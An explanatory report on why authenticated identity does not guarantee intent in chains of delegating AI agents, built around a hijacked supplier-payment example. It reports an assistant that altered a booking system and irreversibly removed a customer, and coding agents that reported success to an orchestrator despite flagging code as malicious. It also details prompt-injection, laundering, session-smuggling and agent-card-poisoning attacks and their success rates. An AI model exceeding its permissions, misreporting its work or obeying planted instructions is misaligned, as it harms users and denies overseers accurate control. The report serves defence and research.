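# Authenticated identity and compromised intent in chains of delegating AI agents

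## What authentication proves about an agent, and what it leaves open

An AI agent is a program that repeatedly calls a language model and acts on the output through tools, online services or other agents. Some agents run unattended, and others act for a user. *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026), a paper from the AI security industry coalition CoSAI, describes that user as one "whose identity and intent are carried into the workflow". Computer security has mature tools for carrying identity but far weaker ones for carrying intent.

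An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. A principal delegates by giving an agent a task and the authority to carry it out. The agent may then delegate part of the task to another agent, which may do the same. Each handover is a hop, and the sequence from the principal to the final action is a delegation chain.

Each hop in a delegation chain usually has two checks. Authentication establishes who sent a message, normally by proof that the sender controls a key. Authorisation determines whether the sender may do what it asks to do. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, similarly distinguishes identity binding, which fixes who acts for whom, from delegation, which limits the authority each agent receives. An agent can pass all of these checks with valid credentials and still have compromised intent, meaning that somebody has hijacked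 it and it pursues a goal its principal did not set.

### A payment to a supplier

Suppose Alice, who keeps the accounts at a small firm, asks her assistant agent to pay a supplier's latest invoice. The assistant asks an invoice agent to read the document. The invoice agent tells a payments agent what to pay and to whom, and the payments agent calls the bank. But an attacker has planted an instruction in the invoice, meant for any software that reads it, to pay a different bank account. The invoice agent follows the instruction, so the payments agent receives the wrong account number and the money goes to the attacker.

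*Identity, Authorization, and Trust in Agentic LLM Systems*, a 2026 conference talk by Vargas, Xu and colleagues, gives a nearly identical example. A user, Sam, asks an email assistant to summarise her unread mail and draft replies. One message is an invoice with five hundred words of hidden instructions, and three hops later an agent starts a wire transfer, which the audit log attributes to Sam. Sam never asked for a payment, so a rule confining her assistant to reading and drafting would have stopped the transfer. A similar rule would not protect Alice, because she did ask for a payment and her agents are meant to pay suppliers; only the account number is wrong.

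### Signatures, certificates and tokens

A digital signature uses two mathematically linked keys. The signer keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key. Software computes the signature from the message and the private key, and anyone with the public key can check it. A valid signature shows that somebody with access to the private key signed exactly these bytes. If anyone later changes even one digit of an account number in the message, the check fails.

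A public key is only a long number, so the recipient also needs to know whose it is. A certificate is a statement, signed by an authority the recipient already trusts, that the key belongs to a particular person, organisation or program.

An access token specifies what its holder is permitted to do and for how long. A token issuer, a server that checks credentials, signs the token, and the agent presents it to the services it calls. OAuth is the common standard for this. Many tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who holds them. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a 2026 post by staff of the US standards institute, stresses that bearer tokens and static API keys (fixed passwords for programs) therefore do not prove identity. A stronger design, proof of possession, requires the agent to sign each request with its own private key, so a thief who copies only the token cannot use it.

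For agents, the standards community has mostly settled on workload identity, a cryptographic identity that belongs to a running program rather than a person. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) describes how the SPIFFE framework provides it. Before issuing a certificate, a SPIFFE server checks properties of the requesting program, such as the system account it runs under and the digest, or fingerprint, of its software image. Two programs with such certificates can then open a mutual TLS connection, an encrypted channel on which each side proves its identity to the other. This covers only a single link, so when a request passes through intermediaries, services further along cannot identify the original caller from the connection. Newer designs therefore attach a signed proof to the request itself.

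Practice lags well behind this. In an industry survey that Otsuka and colleagues cite, only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as separate identities, and 45.6% run them on shared API keys. Three agents that share a key look identical in the logs. For the sake of argument, Alice's chain has none of these faults. Every agent has its own certificate, every message is signed, and every token is fresh and correctly issued.

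### Four questions about one request

When the request arrives, the payments agent might want to know four things about it.

| Question | What could answer it | Answer in Alice's case |
|---|---|---|
| Who sent this? | The sender's certificate and signature | The invoice agent, as expected |
| Was it altered on the way? | The signature over the message | No |
| Was the sender allowed to ask? | The access token and the payments agent's own rules | Yes |
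| Does it follow from what Alice wanted? | Nothing in the credentials | It does not |

Every signature in the chain is valid, and nobody stole a key or broke any cryptography. The account number went wrong inside the invoice agent, after it read the document and before it signed its message, so the signature protected the wrong number against tampering. Checking identity doesn't reveal the error to the bank either, because the request comes from a genuine payments agent with the right to pay. A signature on the invoice itself would have helped against a stranger's forgery, but not against text planted from within the supplier's own billing system.

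Otsuka and colleagues write that workload identity authenticates the container and not the content. It shows which program is communicating but doesn't guarantee what that program will do next. The certificate doesn't cover the model's weights, its standing instructions or the reason for its next call.

It is easy to mistake an answer to the third question for an answer to the fourth. In an essay published by O'Reilly, a developer of a delegation-token protocol describes a chain much like Alice's, in which a payer asks a bookkeeper agent for a payment and the bookkeeper asks a banking agent to make it. The developer says the banking agent needs to know only that the request came from an authorised bookkeeper. This is a sound rule for granting privileges, because the bookkeeper never gains the power to move money, but it is not a sufficient test of whether to pay. In Alice's case, the bookkeeper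 is authorised and the payee is wrong. The essay does go on to distinguish authentication and authorisation from the harder question of whether a downstream action legitimately derives from an upstream instruction.

*Bounded Agents* (2026) similarly distinguishes whether a principal may take an action from whether the action is relevant to the declared task. Alice still needs a stronger test than relevance, because a payment to the attacker's account for the amount on the supplier's invoice looks relevant to paying the supplier.

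Standards bodies treat the fourth question as open. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft from the US National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence, asked the public how an agent might convey the intent of its actions. In November 2026 the centre's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still listed the work as soliciting comments. It is also disputed whether anyone could ever prove intent.

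### Why a line in an invoice can steer an agent

Prompt injection happens when an agent reads some material and wrongly follows text in it as an instruction. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, dates the term to 2022 and gives the example of a recruiter using a system to score CVs. A candidate hides a sentence in the CV telling the system to approve it for interview, and the system treats the sentence as a command, though the developers meant the CV to be data.

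Older systems had versions of the same fault. Telephone networks once carried control tones on the same line as callers' voices, so a person who whistled the right note could operate the switch. *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (Schneier on Security, 2024) recounts that moving the commands to a separate channel fixed this. In SQL injection, text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which fix the command in advance so that the database always treats what the user types as data.

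A language model receives the user's request, the developer's standing instructions and the text of the invoice as one stream of tokens (words and fragments of words), and predicts what comes next. Developers label the parts as user input, tool output and so on, and train models to respect the labels. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) calls such labels useful engineering practice but says they do not create a hard security boundary.

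Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, looked for the reason in models' internal activity. They trained simple classifiers on that activity as the models processed identical passages under different role labels, so the classifiers could learn only the effect of the label. They then gave the models text that sounded like a user but was labelled as tool output. In one model, the classifier gave that text an 88% probability of being the user's and 9% of being tool output. The role that the models internally assigned to the text depended mainly on how it sounded. A planted line that sounds like an instruction from Alice can therefore carry some of her authority, whatever its label.

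David C acknowledges that training and labelling make prompt injection harder. But he expects that no one will ever prevent it as fully as parameterised queries prevent SQL injection, because each defence adds a distinction between instructions and data to a technology that has no such distinction built in.

### Hardy's compiler

The pattern in Alice's chain is older than language models. A program is a confused deputy when someone who lacks its legitimate authority induces it to use that authority for them. The name comes from Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*, which recounts an incident about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

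Tymshare kept a compiler in a directory called SYSX. Users could choose a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. The compiler also wrote usage statistics to a file in SYSX, so the operators gave it a licence to write to any file in that directory. The company's billing records were in the same directory, in a file called (SYSX)BILL. A user learned the name and supplied it as the destination for debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had a licence to write in SYSX, and the billing information was lost.

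Hardy explained why the obvious repairs fail. Refusing names in other directories would block users who had good reasons to send output there. Refusing names in SYSX would block users who had legitimate access to some of its files, and refusing only the billing file would leave other sensitive files unprotected. He attributed the problem to the compiler running with authority from two sources, the user who invoked it and its own licence, with no way to specify which applied to a given write.

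Tymshare first added a system call that let the compiler choose between its two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are unforgeable references that identify an object and grant the right to use it. The user then gives the compiler a capability for the output file instead of a name. A user who has no right to the billing file has no capability for that file and so can't give one to the compiler.

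This cure works because a compiler does what its programmers wrote. The attacker at Tymshare controlled only a file name, and once the programmers had tied each write to the right authority, no file name could change which authority was used. An agent driven by a language model takes its direction from text, some of it written by the attacker, so the attacker can change the agent's goal as well as its target. David C calls such a system an "inherently confusable deputy". Capabilities still help when the principal can name the target in advance. If Alice had attached the right to pay one known account and no other, the planted line would have had no effect. But she left her agents to find the account number in the invoice, so they took it from the attacker's document.

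A chain of agents also lets the attacker get around a sensible division of permissions. The invoice agent, which has no access to the bank, can ask an agent that does. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) identifies this as a failure specific to delegation, in which an agent without a permission makes a request to one that has it, and the receiving agent treats the request as legitimately authorized.

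### Five ways to lose Alice's intent

Injection is only one route to the wrong payment, and authentication does more against some of the others.

Authentication helps most against stolen keys. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from six agencies in five countries, warns that attackers can steal agents' keys and tokens when organisations leave them unchanged for long periods, share them between agents or protect them poorly. Short lifetimes and proof of possession address much of this risk. In *Delegation Without Trust*, Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) built a server that ties each token to its holder's workload identity, and it accepted none of 200,000 forged tokens. A stolen token did work when the attacker could also present the victim's workload identity. They state this as an assumption of the design, which is fair, but it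 means the protection depends on how well that identity is guarded.

Authentication gives only partial protection against tampered software. If an intruder replaces the invoice agent's program, the check on its software image can prevent the replacement from getting a certificate. That check compares the image with a registered one, so it misses tampering before registration and does not cover instructions the agent loads later. Special hardware can also attest that unmodified code is running in an isolated part of the processor, but Otsuka and colleagues point out that it will run a hijacked agent just as reliably.

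A malicious operator, such as a dishonest firm that runs the invoice agent as a service, passes authentication because it is who it claims to be. Authentication gives the payments agent the operator's name, which is useful if Alice tries to recover her money, but little evidence of whether the operator is honest. In A2A, a protocol for communication between agents, each agent publishes a card listing its skills and its operator. Even a signed card is the operator's own declaration, and no outside party vouches for how the agent behaves.

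Prompt injection does not alter an agent's credentials. The hijacked invoice agent keeps its valid key, and issuing a new one would not protect it the next time it read the same invoice. Audit logs may also be misleading. In one scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate's guidance, an attacker takes over a minor tool that a procurement agent uses and approves payments through it. The audit records look legitimate because the actions run under a trusted agent's identity, and this delays detection.

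An agent can also make an honest error without any attacker being involved. The invoice agent might misread a digit or pick up last month's bill. An agent can also understand the goal but pursue it in a way its principal would have refused. In August 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) highlighted a news report of an AI assistant that a user had asked to book gym classes. The assistant altered the booking system to reserve classes beyond the permitted period and removed another customer from a waiting list, which it could not undo. Authentication can establish which agent made such a mistake, but it does not affect whether the agent makes it.

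A dishonest operator, a planted line of text and a misread digit can all produce identical messages with the same valid signature, so the payments agent can't easily tell which was the cause.

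## How a hijacked agent passes its instructions on under a valid identity

In Alice's chain, the attacker wrote only to the invoice agent, which then passed the false account number to the payments agent as part of its ordinary work.

Attacks often spread between agents through a hijacked agent that still has a valid identity. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) reviews three studies of attacks that spread between agents and observes that none of the attacks required access to the channel between agents, because the hijacked agent relayed the instructions. Encrypting and signing that channel therefore does not hinder the attacker.

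### How planted text becomes a colleague's request

Once the invoice agent follows the planted line, it still tries to get the invoice paid, as Alice's assistant asked, but to the wrong party. It normally extracts the details the payments agent needs and puts them in its own words instead of forwarding the whole document. The payments agent therefore receives a short signed request with a supplier, an amount and an account number.

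Many systems filter incoming text for signs of injection, such as sentences addressed to an AI rather than to a human reader, orders to disregard earlier instructions, false urgency, or white text on a white background. These signs appear in the text that hijacked the first agent. They serve no purpose in the message to the second agent, so the first agent drops them when it rewrites the instructions. The second message is then an ordinary payment request, and a filter that examines only wording can't detect the attack.

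Some attacks do copy themselves word for word. The same survey describes an experiment in which a single doctored image, given to one agent, spread from agent to agent until it reached about a million simulated agents. One team that studied self-replicating emails built a filter that detects copying by comparing each new message with the thread before it. Such a filter has much less matching text to detect when an agent paraphrases the instructions. Labels marking text as coming from an untrusted source would help only if they survived the paraphrasing.

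The receiving agent also has reasons to comply. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) notes that agents often treat one another's messages as trusted analysis, plans or approvals. Approvals are especially problematic because, as *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (2026) points out, an agent whose standing instructions are intact may still forward a forged claim of authority that it found in a document. For instance, the invoice agent might add that Alice has already approved the change of account. The agent's signature proves only that it made this claim, but a careless reader could take the signature as proof that Alice approved the change.

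Ye and colleagues found that models assign roles to text largely by how it sounds, which makes the problem worse. In a single agent, planted text has to sound like the user even though it is labeled as a tool's output. Once the hijacked invoice agent passes the instructions to another agent, the sound and the label match, because the message both reads like a request from the invoice agent and comes from it.

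An attack can also fail when an agent rewrites the instructions and leaves out a part the attack depends on. In a small experiment in *An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems* (2026), three agents shared a group chat and a secret. An injection got one of them to reveal the secret in the chat, but the other two did not repeat it.

### A command that models refuse from a person and accept from a peer

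Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025), in *The Dark Side of LLMs*, tested whether a model that refuses a harmful command will carry it out when another agent asks. They used each of 18 models available in July 2025 to run an agent with access to a Linux command line. They then sent the agent commands by three routes, trying to make it install malware that would give an attacker control of the machine.

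| Route | How the command arrived | Models that ran it at least once |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | A hostile user typed it | 17 of 18 (94.4%) |
| Retrieved document | An innocent user asked a question, and the agent looked up a document with hidden text | 15 of 18 (83.3%) |
| Peer agent | A first agent read the document and asked a second agent, which had the command line, to run the command | 18 of 18 (100%) |

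The differences come from three models. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B refused the command when it came from a document, and Llama 4 refused it when it came from a document or a user. All three ran it when it came from a peer agent. The user noticed nothing in any of these cases, because the system still answered the original question correctly.

Lupinacci and colleagues counted a model as vulnerable if a single attempt succeeded, and they tested each model on six wordings of the attack with up to three runs per wording. A score of 100% therefore means that every model failed at least once in as many as 18 tries. The best wording for the document route had a success rate of 78%, and the best for the peer route had a rate of 100%, so the counting rule does not fully explain the gap between the routes.

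The cause of the gap is less clear. Lupinacci and colleagues attribute it to trust, saying that models seem to apply laxer rules to other agents than to people. But two other things changed along with the sender. On the first two routes, the command came with manipulative text that demanded immediate action and told the model to ignore what it knew, and such text can make a model more cautious. On the peer route, the first agent sent only the command. The second agent also had a different job, which was only to execute the first agent's instructions and return the output. A fairer test of trust would give an agent with that same job the same bare command from a person. The cause matters less for anyone defending a chain, since a real relay would strip out the manipulative text and a real specialist agent would have a similar job.

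They also gave the agents minimal security instructions, essentially a request to work efficiently and securely, to measure what the models would do unaided. A company would be taking an unusual risk if it deployed agents with full command-line access and no further safeguards, though the researchers cite popular open-source projects that do so.

Lupinacci and colleagues also found a case in which passing the task to a second agent stopped the attack. They gave three of the models a tool meant only to test whether a network address responds. When a model read the malicious text directly, an attacker could still smuggle in a second command after the address. In the two-agent version the attack failed every time, because the second agent picked out the address, which was all its tool required, and ignored the rest. When the researchers replaced the tool with a file-search program that can also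 run other programs, the attack worked again on all three models, even through a peer. So a tool with a narrow purpose protects a chain only if its options are narrow too. The researchers summarise the models' behaviour as "capability implies permission", meaning that an agent tends to treat having a tool as permission to use it.

### Results that travel back up the chain

Requests are obvious candidates for authorisation checks, but results usually aren't subject to them because they don't request anything. Results still influence what the receiving agents do, and those agents often have the most authority.

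Many multi-agent systems have an orchestrator, an agent that divides a task among specialist agents and uses their reports to decide what to do next. In *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025) attacked these reports. They distinguish the data an agent returns, such as the text of a file, from metadata about how the work went, such as progress updates and error messages. An orchestrator has to act on the metadata because it must try something else when a step fails.

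In the simplest attack Triedman and colleagues describe, a user asks to see a file, and the orchestrator sends the request to a file-reading agent. The file contains a program and text that imitates an error message, saying that the system can only open the file by running it. The file-reading agent reports this message as its result. The orchestrator, still trying to show the user the file, asks a code-running agent to run it, and the program gives the attacker control of the computer. Triedman and colleagues call this laundering, because the attacker's request comes back as the trusted output of a trusted agent. They also identify it as Hardy's confused deputy. It is also prompt injection as defined in this report, though they prefer to keep the terms separate because the planted text targets how the system coordinates its agents rather than a single agent's task.

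They tried the attack on three open-source frameworks, AutoGen, Crew AI and MetaGPT, with four models from the GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 families. In the main version, a web page led the system to download and run the program. The average success rate across models was between 45% and 64%, depending on the framework and orchestrator, and individual combinations ranged from 2% to 100%. Three older injection templates, which gave the agents plain instructions instead of a false error, succeeded at most 1% of the time.

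Systems using GPT-4o never ran the malicious code when a user asked for it outright, but they ran it in 58% to 90% of trials when the request was disguised as a step in reading a web page. The model's refusal training evidently worked on requests that were recognisably harmful, and the false error message hid the harm in this one.

One agent's refusal didn't reliably stop the others. In one AutoGen run, the coding agent declined to write malicious code, so the file-reading agent wrote some itself, with a comment warning against executing it. The code-running agent then executed it. In several Crew AI runs, the coding agent recognised the code as malicious and put warnings in it, but reported success to the orchestrator, which acted on that report and ordered the code to run.

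Triedman and colleagues changed the frameworks' default settings as little as possible and tested no defences. The success rates also depended a good deal on the set-up. The web attack succeeded against MetaGPT 45% of the time, compared with only 3% for the local-file version. When a single web page carried both the message and the program, the rates on AutoGen dropped to around 20%. The mechanism will probably persist even if these rates change, because an orchestrator that ignored error reports would be of little use.

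Alice's chain has the same weak point. Suppose her assistant asks the invoice agent only for a summary, and the summary says that the supplier has changed banks and gives a false account number. The assistant then writes the payment request itself. A rule forbidding the invoice agent to contact the payments agent would not help, because Alice's own assistant sends the false number.

### A conversation inside an authenticated session

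In the examples so far, benign agents read malicious content. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, studied what a malicious agent can do once a benign agent has opened a session with it. The group used the A2A protocol, whose sessions are stateful, meaning that both sides keep a memory of the conversation. A remote agent can therefore ask follow-up questions before it answers. Unit 42 calls the abuse of this feature "agent session smuggling".

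In one demonstration, a user's financial assistant asks a malicious remote research assistant for a briefing on market news. In the first version, the research assistant asks a series of harmless-looking clarifying questions, and the financial assistant gradually discloses its standing instructions, its tools and the user's earlier conversation. In the second version, the research assistant describes some extra steps as part of processing the request, and the financial assistant buys ten shares that the user never asked for. Both times the user also gets the news briefing, which is all that a typical chat interface would show.

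An attacker can do more through a conversation than through a document, because a document stays the same when the target resists. A hostile agent that runs on a language model can adapt each question to the last answer and build up to a request that would look suspicious if it came first.

Palo Alto Networks says explicitly that the technique reveals no vulnerability in A2A. The protocol carried each message to the right party and kept the session intact, as intended. The weakness is that the financial assistant treats whatever its partner sends as part of the task, which could happen over any protocol that remembers earlier turns. Changing the protocol's cryptography would not have prevented the share purchase. The company considers the risk lower where one administrator controls all the agents and higher where they belong to different organisations, which is the situation A2A is designed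 for.

These two demonstrations showed that the attack is possible but gave no success rate. Palo Alto Networks, which sells products against such attacks, had not seen it outside the laboratory. However, real incidents have begun with text planted for an agent, including the 2026 compromise of the coding assistant Cline.

### What a signature on an agent card covers

Before one agent delegates to another over A2A, it reads the other's agent card to find out what that agent can do. The card includes descriptions in ordinary language. In many designs, the delegating agent's software pastes the card into its model's input so that the model can choose a suitable partner. An attacker can therefore write an instruction in the description and wait for a delegating agent to read it. In *One Agent to Rule Them All*, Cohen identifies this step, in which an outsider's text becomes part of the delegating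 agent's instructions, as the weakness that lets one malicious agent take over a whole system.

Keysight's *Agent Card Poisoning* describes a simulated hotel booking. Keysight, which sells network-testing equipment, ran the test itself. Before any user makes a request, a host agent, which takes users' requests and delegates them, collects the cards of all the remote agents it knows. One card contains a planted instruction. A user then submits a booking with a name, travel dates and payment card details. The host gives the model the request, all the agent cards and its list of tools, and asks for a plan. The model's plan first sends the whole booking to an address the attacker controls and then delegates to the hotel agent as normal.

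Keysight's article shows that the sequence can happen in a host built this way, but not how often it would succeed against current models. It gives no success rate, does not identify the model, and goes on to promote a product that can simulate the attack. Because the host shows its model every card it has stored, a poisoned card might influence a task that the host assigns to another agent. The attacker's agent and the host would not need to exchange any messages after the card arrived.

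The usual advice is for operators to sign their agents' cards. This defeats a common trick in which an attacker publishes a card that closely imitates a well-known agent's. But a card containing a planted instruction will still have a valid signature if the operator is malicious, or if an intruder can edit the description before the operator signs it. Palo Alto Networks recommends signed cards but concedes that they do not prevent somebody from subverting a trusted agent. It also warns of agents that behave well until others depend on them and then change their behaviour or their cards, and the new cards would also have valid signatures.

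A host can reduce the danger by using ordinary software to choose partners by matching skill codes from a fixed list, so that the free-text description never reaches its model. The host would lose some flexibility, since the appeal of language models in this role is that they can judge from a description whether an unfamiliar agent suits the task.

### Injection rates in newer models

Triedman and colleagues and Lupinacci and colleagues tested models that are now well out of date, and developers have since trained models specifically to resist injection. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests by Gray Swan, a security firm that collects successful attacks. On 1,810 of these attacks, covering coding, tool use and computer use, the estimated chance that at least one of fifteen attempts would succeed was 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 8.5% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra. On Gray Swan's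 general injection test, the rate after fifteen attempts fell from 5.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model matched or improved on Opus 5's results, at least approximately, on every injection test it includes. The laboratories may not have used the same set of attacks, so the figures are more reliable for comparing a model with its predecessor than for comparing companies.

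Attack success rates were much lower in OpenAI's internal tests. For indirect attacks, which arrive in outside content, the rate fell from 3.77% to 0.21% per query between the two models. An automated attacker generated those attacks, and OpenAI uses the same approach to train its models, so GPT-6 Astra had already been trained against similar attacks. The Gray Swan result is probably a better guide to how the model would perform against an unfamiliar attacker.

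Opus 5 also had no failures in 129 browser scenarios. If each scenario were one independent trial, a model with a true failure rate of 2.3% would still pass all 129 about one time in twenty. The result is very good, but it doesn't rule out a failure rate of one in a hundred, which would matter if an attacker sent the same invoice to thousands of firms.

The number of attempts and the place where the text appears can matter as much as the model. In February 2026 figures for Claude Opus 4.6 reported by VentureBeat, all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment failed. When the model operated a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the success rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. With safeguards, it reached 57.1%. If the attempts had been independent, a 17.8% chance each time would have given the attacker a 95% chance of success within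 fifteen tries. The observed rate was still below 80% after 200, which suggests that attacks succeed early in some scenarios and almost never in others. An average over scenarios therefore gives a firm only a rough idea of the risk to its own agent.

TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes a similar difference for GPT-5.6, which resisted direct attacks better than attacks through tools and outside content. *Where You Inject Matters* (2026) found that instructions planted in Slack messages were especially effective against Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.6 and GPT-5.4. In code repositories, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.6 were more susceptible to text in documentation than in raw code or data files. People use chat messages and documentation to tell one another what to do, and agents use messages the same way, so a model has some reason to look for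 instructions in all of them.

*TrustMI* (2026) describes a way to alter a model's trust in the user directly. The method finds a direction *v* in the model's internal activity that corresponds to this trust, then replaces the activity *h* at one layer with *h* + *αv*. A positive *α* raises trust and a negative one lowers it. In one example, Qwen3.5-27B, acting as a banking agent, read a list of transactions containing a planted request for a transfer. Given the same planted text, it refused the transfer and finished the user's task when *α* was −2, but sent the money when *α* was +2. This makes it plausible that anything that raises a model's trust, including a message from an approved partner, also makes the model easier to hijack, though it doesn't show that an agent's certificate raises the same internal quantity.

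Measurements of whole chains lag behind measurements of single models. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* tests fourteen kinds of attack, with fifty versions of each, on a six-agent system for analysing financial documents. It appeared in September 2026 but uses three models from 2024: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3. It reports the highest success rate among the three, after revising attacks that failed, so its results describe the worst case for old models. *An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems* tried to extract sensitive information from an A2A system with a root agent and several sub-agents. One prompt failed in all five trials, then succeeded in three of five when it was repeated up to fifteen times. Five trials are too few to estimate either success rate precisely. A prompt with a true success rate of 45% would fail in all five about one time in twenty, and three successes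 in five are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%.

OpenAI's simulated message board is the closest thing to a test of how a current model responds to instructions from peer agents. An agent with a browsing task finds a board where other agents have apparently left instructions to disclose private information or approve illicit access. GPT-5.6 Sol engaged with the board in 84% of samples and followed the instructions in 52%. GPT-6 Astra engaged in 27% and never followed them. OpenAI repeatedly revised the test to provoke the behaviour, so Sol's rate does not estimate how often it would do this in everyday use, but the improvement from Sol to Astra is large.

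Even so, the board presents an easier problem than Alice's. Its messages come from strangers with whom the user wanted no contact, and they ask for plainly improper things. In Alice's case, the payments agent gets a proper-looking request from a partner it is meant to serve. OpenAI states that these measurements don't cover how readily its agents communicate with other agents working for the same user in Codex, its coding system, although it noticed them doing so in internal testing.

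The chance that an attack reaches the bank is the chance that it hijacks an agent that reads outside material, multiplied by the chance that the next agent then accepts the request. Training has sharply reduced the chance of a hijack, but the chance of acceptance may still be close to one, because a good model has no more reason than a bad one to refuse a routine payment. The chance of a hijack also grows with the number of agents that read outside material. If ten agents each had an independent 2% chance of being hijacked by a hostile document, the rate Opus 5 showed after fifteen attempts, the chance that at least one would be hijacked would be about 18%. A firm's strongest model is therefore probably more useful in the agent that opens the post than in the payments agent.

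## When trust in one agent extends to the agents behind it

The payments agent in Alice's chain takes requests only from the invoice agent. Suppose the invoice agent can't read scanned documents, so it sends them to a scanning agent that turns the images into text. The payments agent has no certificate for the scanning agent and may have no record of it. But if the scanning agent returns a false account number, the payments agent will still send the money to the wrong place. This is an example of transitive trust, where C trusts B, B has accepted work from A, and so C in effect relies on A and on everything A read.

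When the payments agent trusts the invoice agent, it may be relying on the invoice agent's identity, the accuracy of its reports, or its choice of sources. A certificate supports only trust in the agent's identity, since a genuine invoice agent can still misread a digit or follow a planted instruction. Accurate reporting doesn't show that the agent chooses its sources well, because an agent that copies every account number correctly will also copy a forged one. A test on a thousand genuine invoices would not reveal this problem.

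Some multi-agent systems score agents on their past accuracy. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* describes how an attacker can exploit this by compromising a low-scoring agent and using it to mislead a high-scoring one, whose recommendations users accept even though it earned its score using other sources. The same paper warns of approval agents that treat an earlier agent's stated confidence as independent validation. The invoice agent's 95% confidence in an account number may mean only that the digits were easy to read.

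### What "speaks for" means

Researchers at Digital Equipment Corporation developed a logic for questions like these in the early 1990s. *Authentication in Distributed Systems* (Lampson, Abadi and colleagues, 1992) starts with a user who logs in to a workstation. The workstation runs an accounting program, which asks a server on another machine for a file, and the server has to decide whose request this is. A companion paper, *A Calculus for Access Control in Distributed Systems* (Abadi, Burrows and colleagues, 1993), develops the mathematics.

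The logic concerns statements made by parties, which can be people, programs, machines or cryptographic keys. The two papers call these parties "principals", a word this report uses more narrowly. "A says s" means that the system may proceed as though A had made the statement s. Lampson and colleagues note that A may not be present and may never have seen s.

"A speaks for B", written A ⇒ B, means that A's statements count as B's:

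If A ⇒ B and A says s, then B says s.

In this logic, for example, a key speaks for its owner, and each member of a group speaks for the group. The relation is transitive, so if A speaks for B (A ⇒ B) and B ⇒ C, then A ⇒ C. Lampson and colleagues also adopt a handoff rule, under which B can make A speak for it by saying so. Anyone who already speaks for B can therefore extend the same power to others. If Alice's assistant speaks for her without restriction, it can make the invoice agent speak for her too, and the invoice agent can do the same for the scanning agent, without asking Alice. Lampson and colleagues concede that the general rule is too powerful in some cases, and Abadi and colleagues declined to adopt it because any member of a group could then add new members.

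Quoting is much weaker, because "B, quoting Alice, says s" means only that B says that Alice says s. Lampson and colleagues warn that B "could be mistaken or lying". A third form, "B for Alice", adds evidence of delegation. It requires Alice to state that B may act for her, and B to accept and then quote her. In their system, Alice's statement expires after about 30 minutes unless she renews it.

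In the table, s is the request to pay the attacker's account.

| Form of the request | What it establishes |
|---|---|
| Alice says s | Alice, or something that speaks for her, made the request |
| The invoice agent, quoting Alice, says s | The invoice agent claims that Alice made the request |
| The invoice agent, for Alice, says s | The invoice agent makes that claim, and Alice did delegate to it |

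### The assumption that fails in Alice's chain

Leaving out Alice's assistant for simplicity, the payments agent can reason as follows:

1. The signature is valid, so the key K says that Alice says s.
2. The certificate shows that K speaks for the invoice agent, so the invoice agent says that Alice says s.
3. Alice delegated to the invoice agent, so the invoice agent, for Alice, says s.
4. The payments agent's access rule trusts the invoice agent, acting for Alice, on payments. So s holds, and the payments agent pays.

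The first three steps still hold after the hijack, because the invoice agent did send the message and Alice did delegate to it. The fourth step assumes what Abadi and colleagues write as "A controls s", meaning that if A says s, then s is true. Lampson and colleagues give a command a truth value by reading it as the claim that carrying it out would be a good thing. Paying the attacker would not be a good thing, so the assumption fails when the invoice agent is hijacked.

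If the firm had instead declared that the invoice agent speaks for Alice, it would follow in the logic that Alice says s. That declaration would then be the false assumption, and the audit log would record a request she never made. Quoting at least keeps the log accurate, since the invoice agent did claim that Alice wanted the payment.

The assumption was more reasonable for the programs of 1992. Lampson and colleagues treat a program as something that obeys a specification. Before running a program, a machine can check its digest, much as SPIFFE does, and look for a certificate stating that the digest speaks for a named, trusted program. If the code determines how the program behaves, the digest is good evidence that the program will follow its specification. The digest is much weaker evidence about an agent driven by a language model, because a line in an invoice can redirect the agent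 without changing the digest.

The logic lets a server base its decision on the intermediary as well as the person. Abadi and colleagues describe a file server that refuses requests from a workstation known to be malicious, even when a legitimate user has logged in to it. *Bounded Agents* takes the same approach for AI agents, deciding each request based on which party is acting and where it is in the chain. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) treats an unconditional "speaks for" as only one kind of delegation. It also offers kinds that stop after a fixed number of hops or need approval from several parties.

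In a longer chain, the bank needs to know which agent checked each delegation. Suppose it receives a request from "the payments agent for (the invoice agent for Alice)". Abadi and colleagues show that this is a stronger claim than "(the payments agent for the invoice agent) for Alice". In the second case, the payments agent need not have checked that Alice delegated to the invoice agent, or even that Alice exists. A bank that ignores the brackets might assume that the payments agent verified something it never did.

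### Results from an untrusted helper

Designers of the Java programming language had to deal with transitive trust inside a single computer. A Java application can run code from strangers, such as an applet embedded in a web page, alongside trusted libraries that have access to the user's files. An applet that isn't allowed to delete a file might call a trusted library to delete it, which would make the library a confused deputy.

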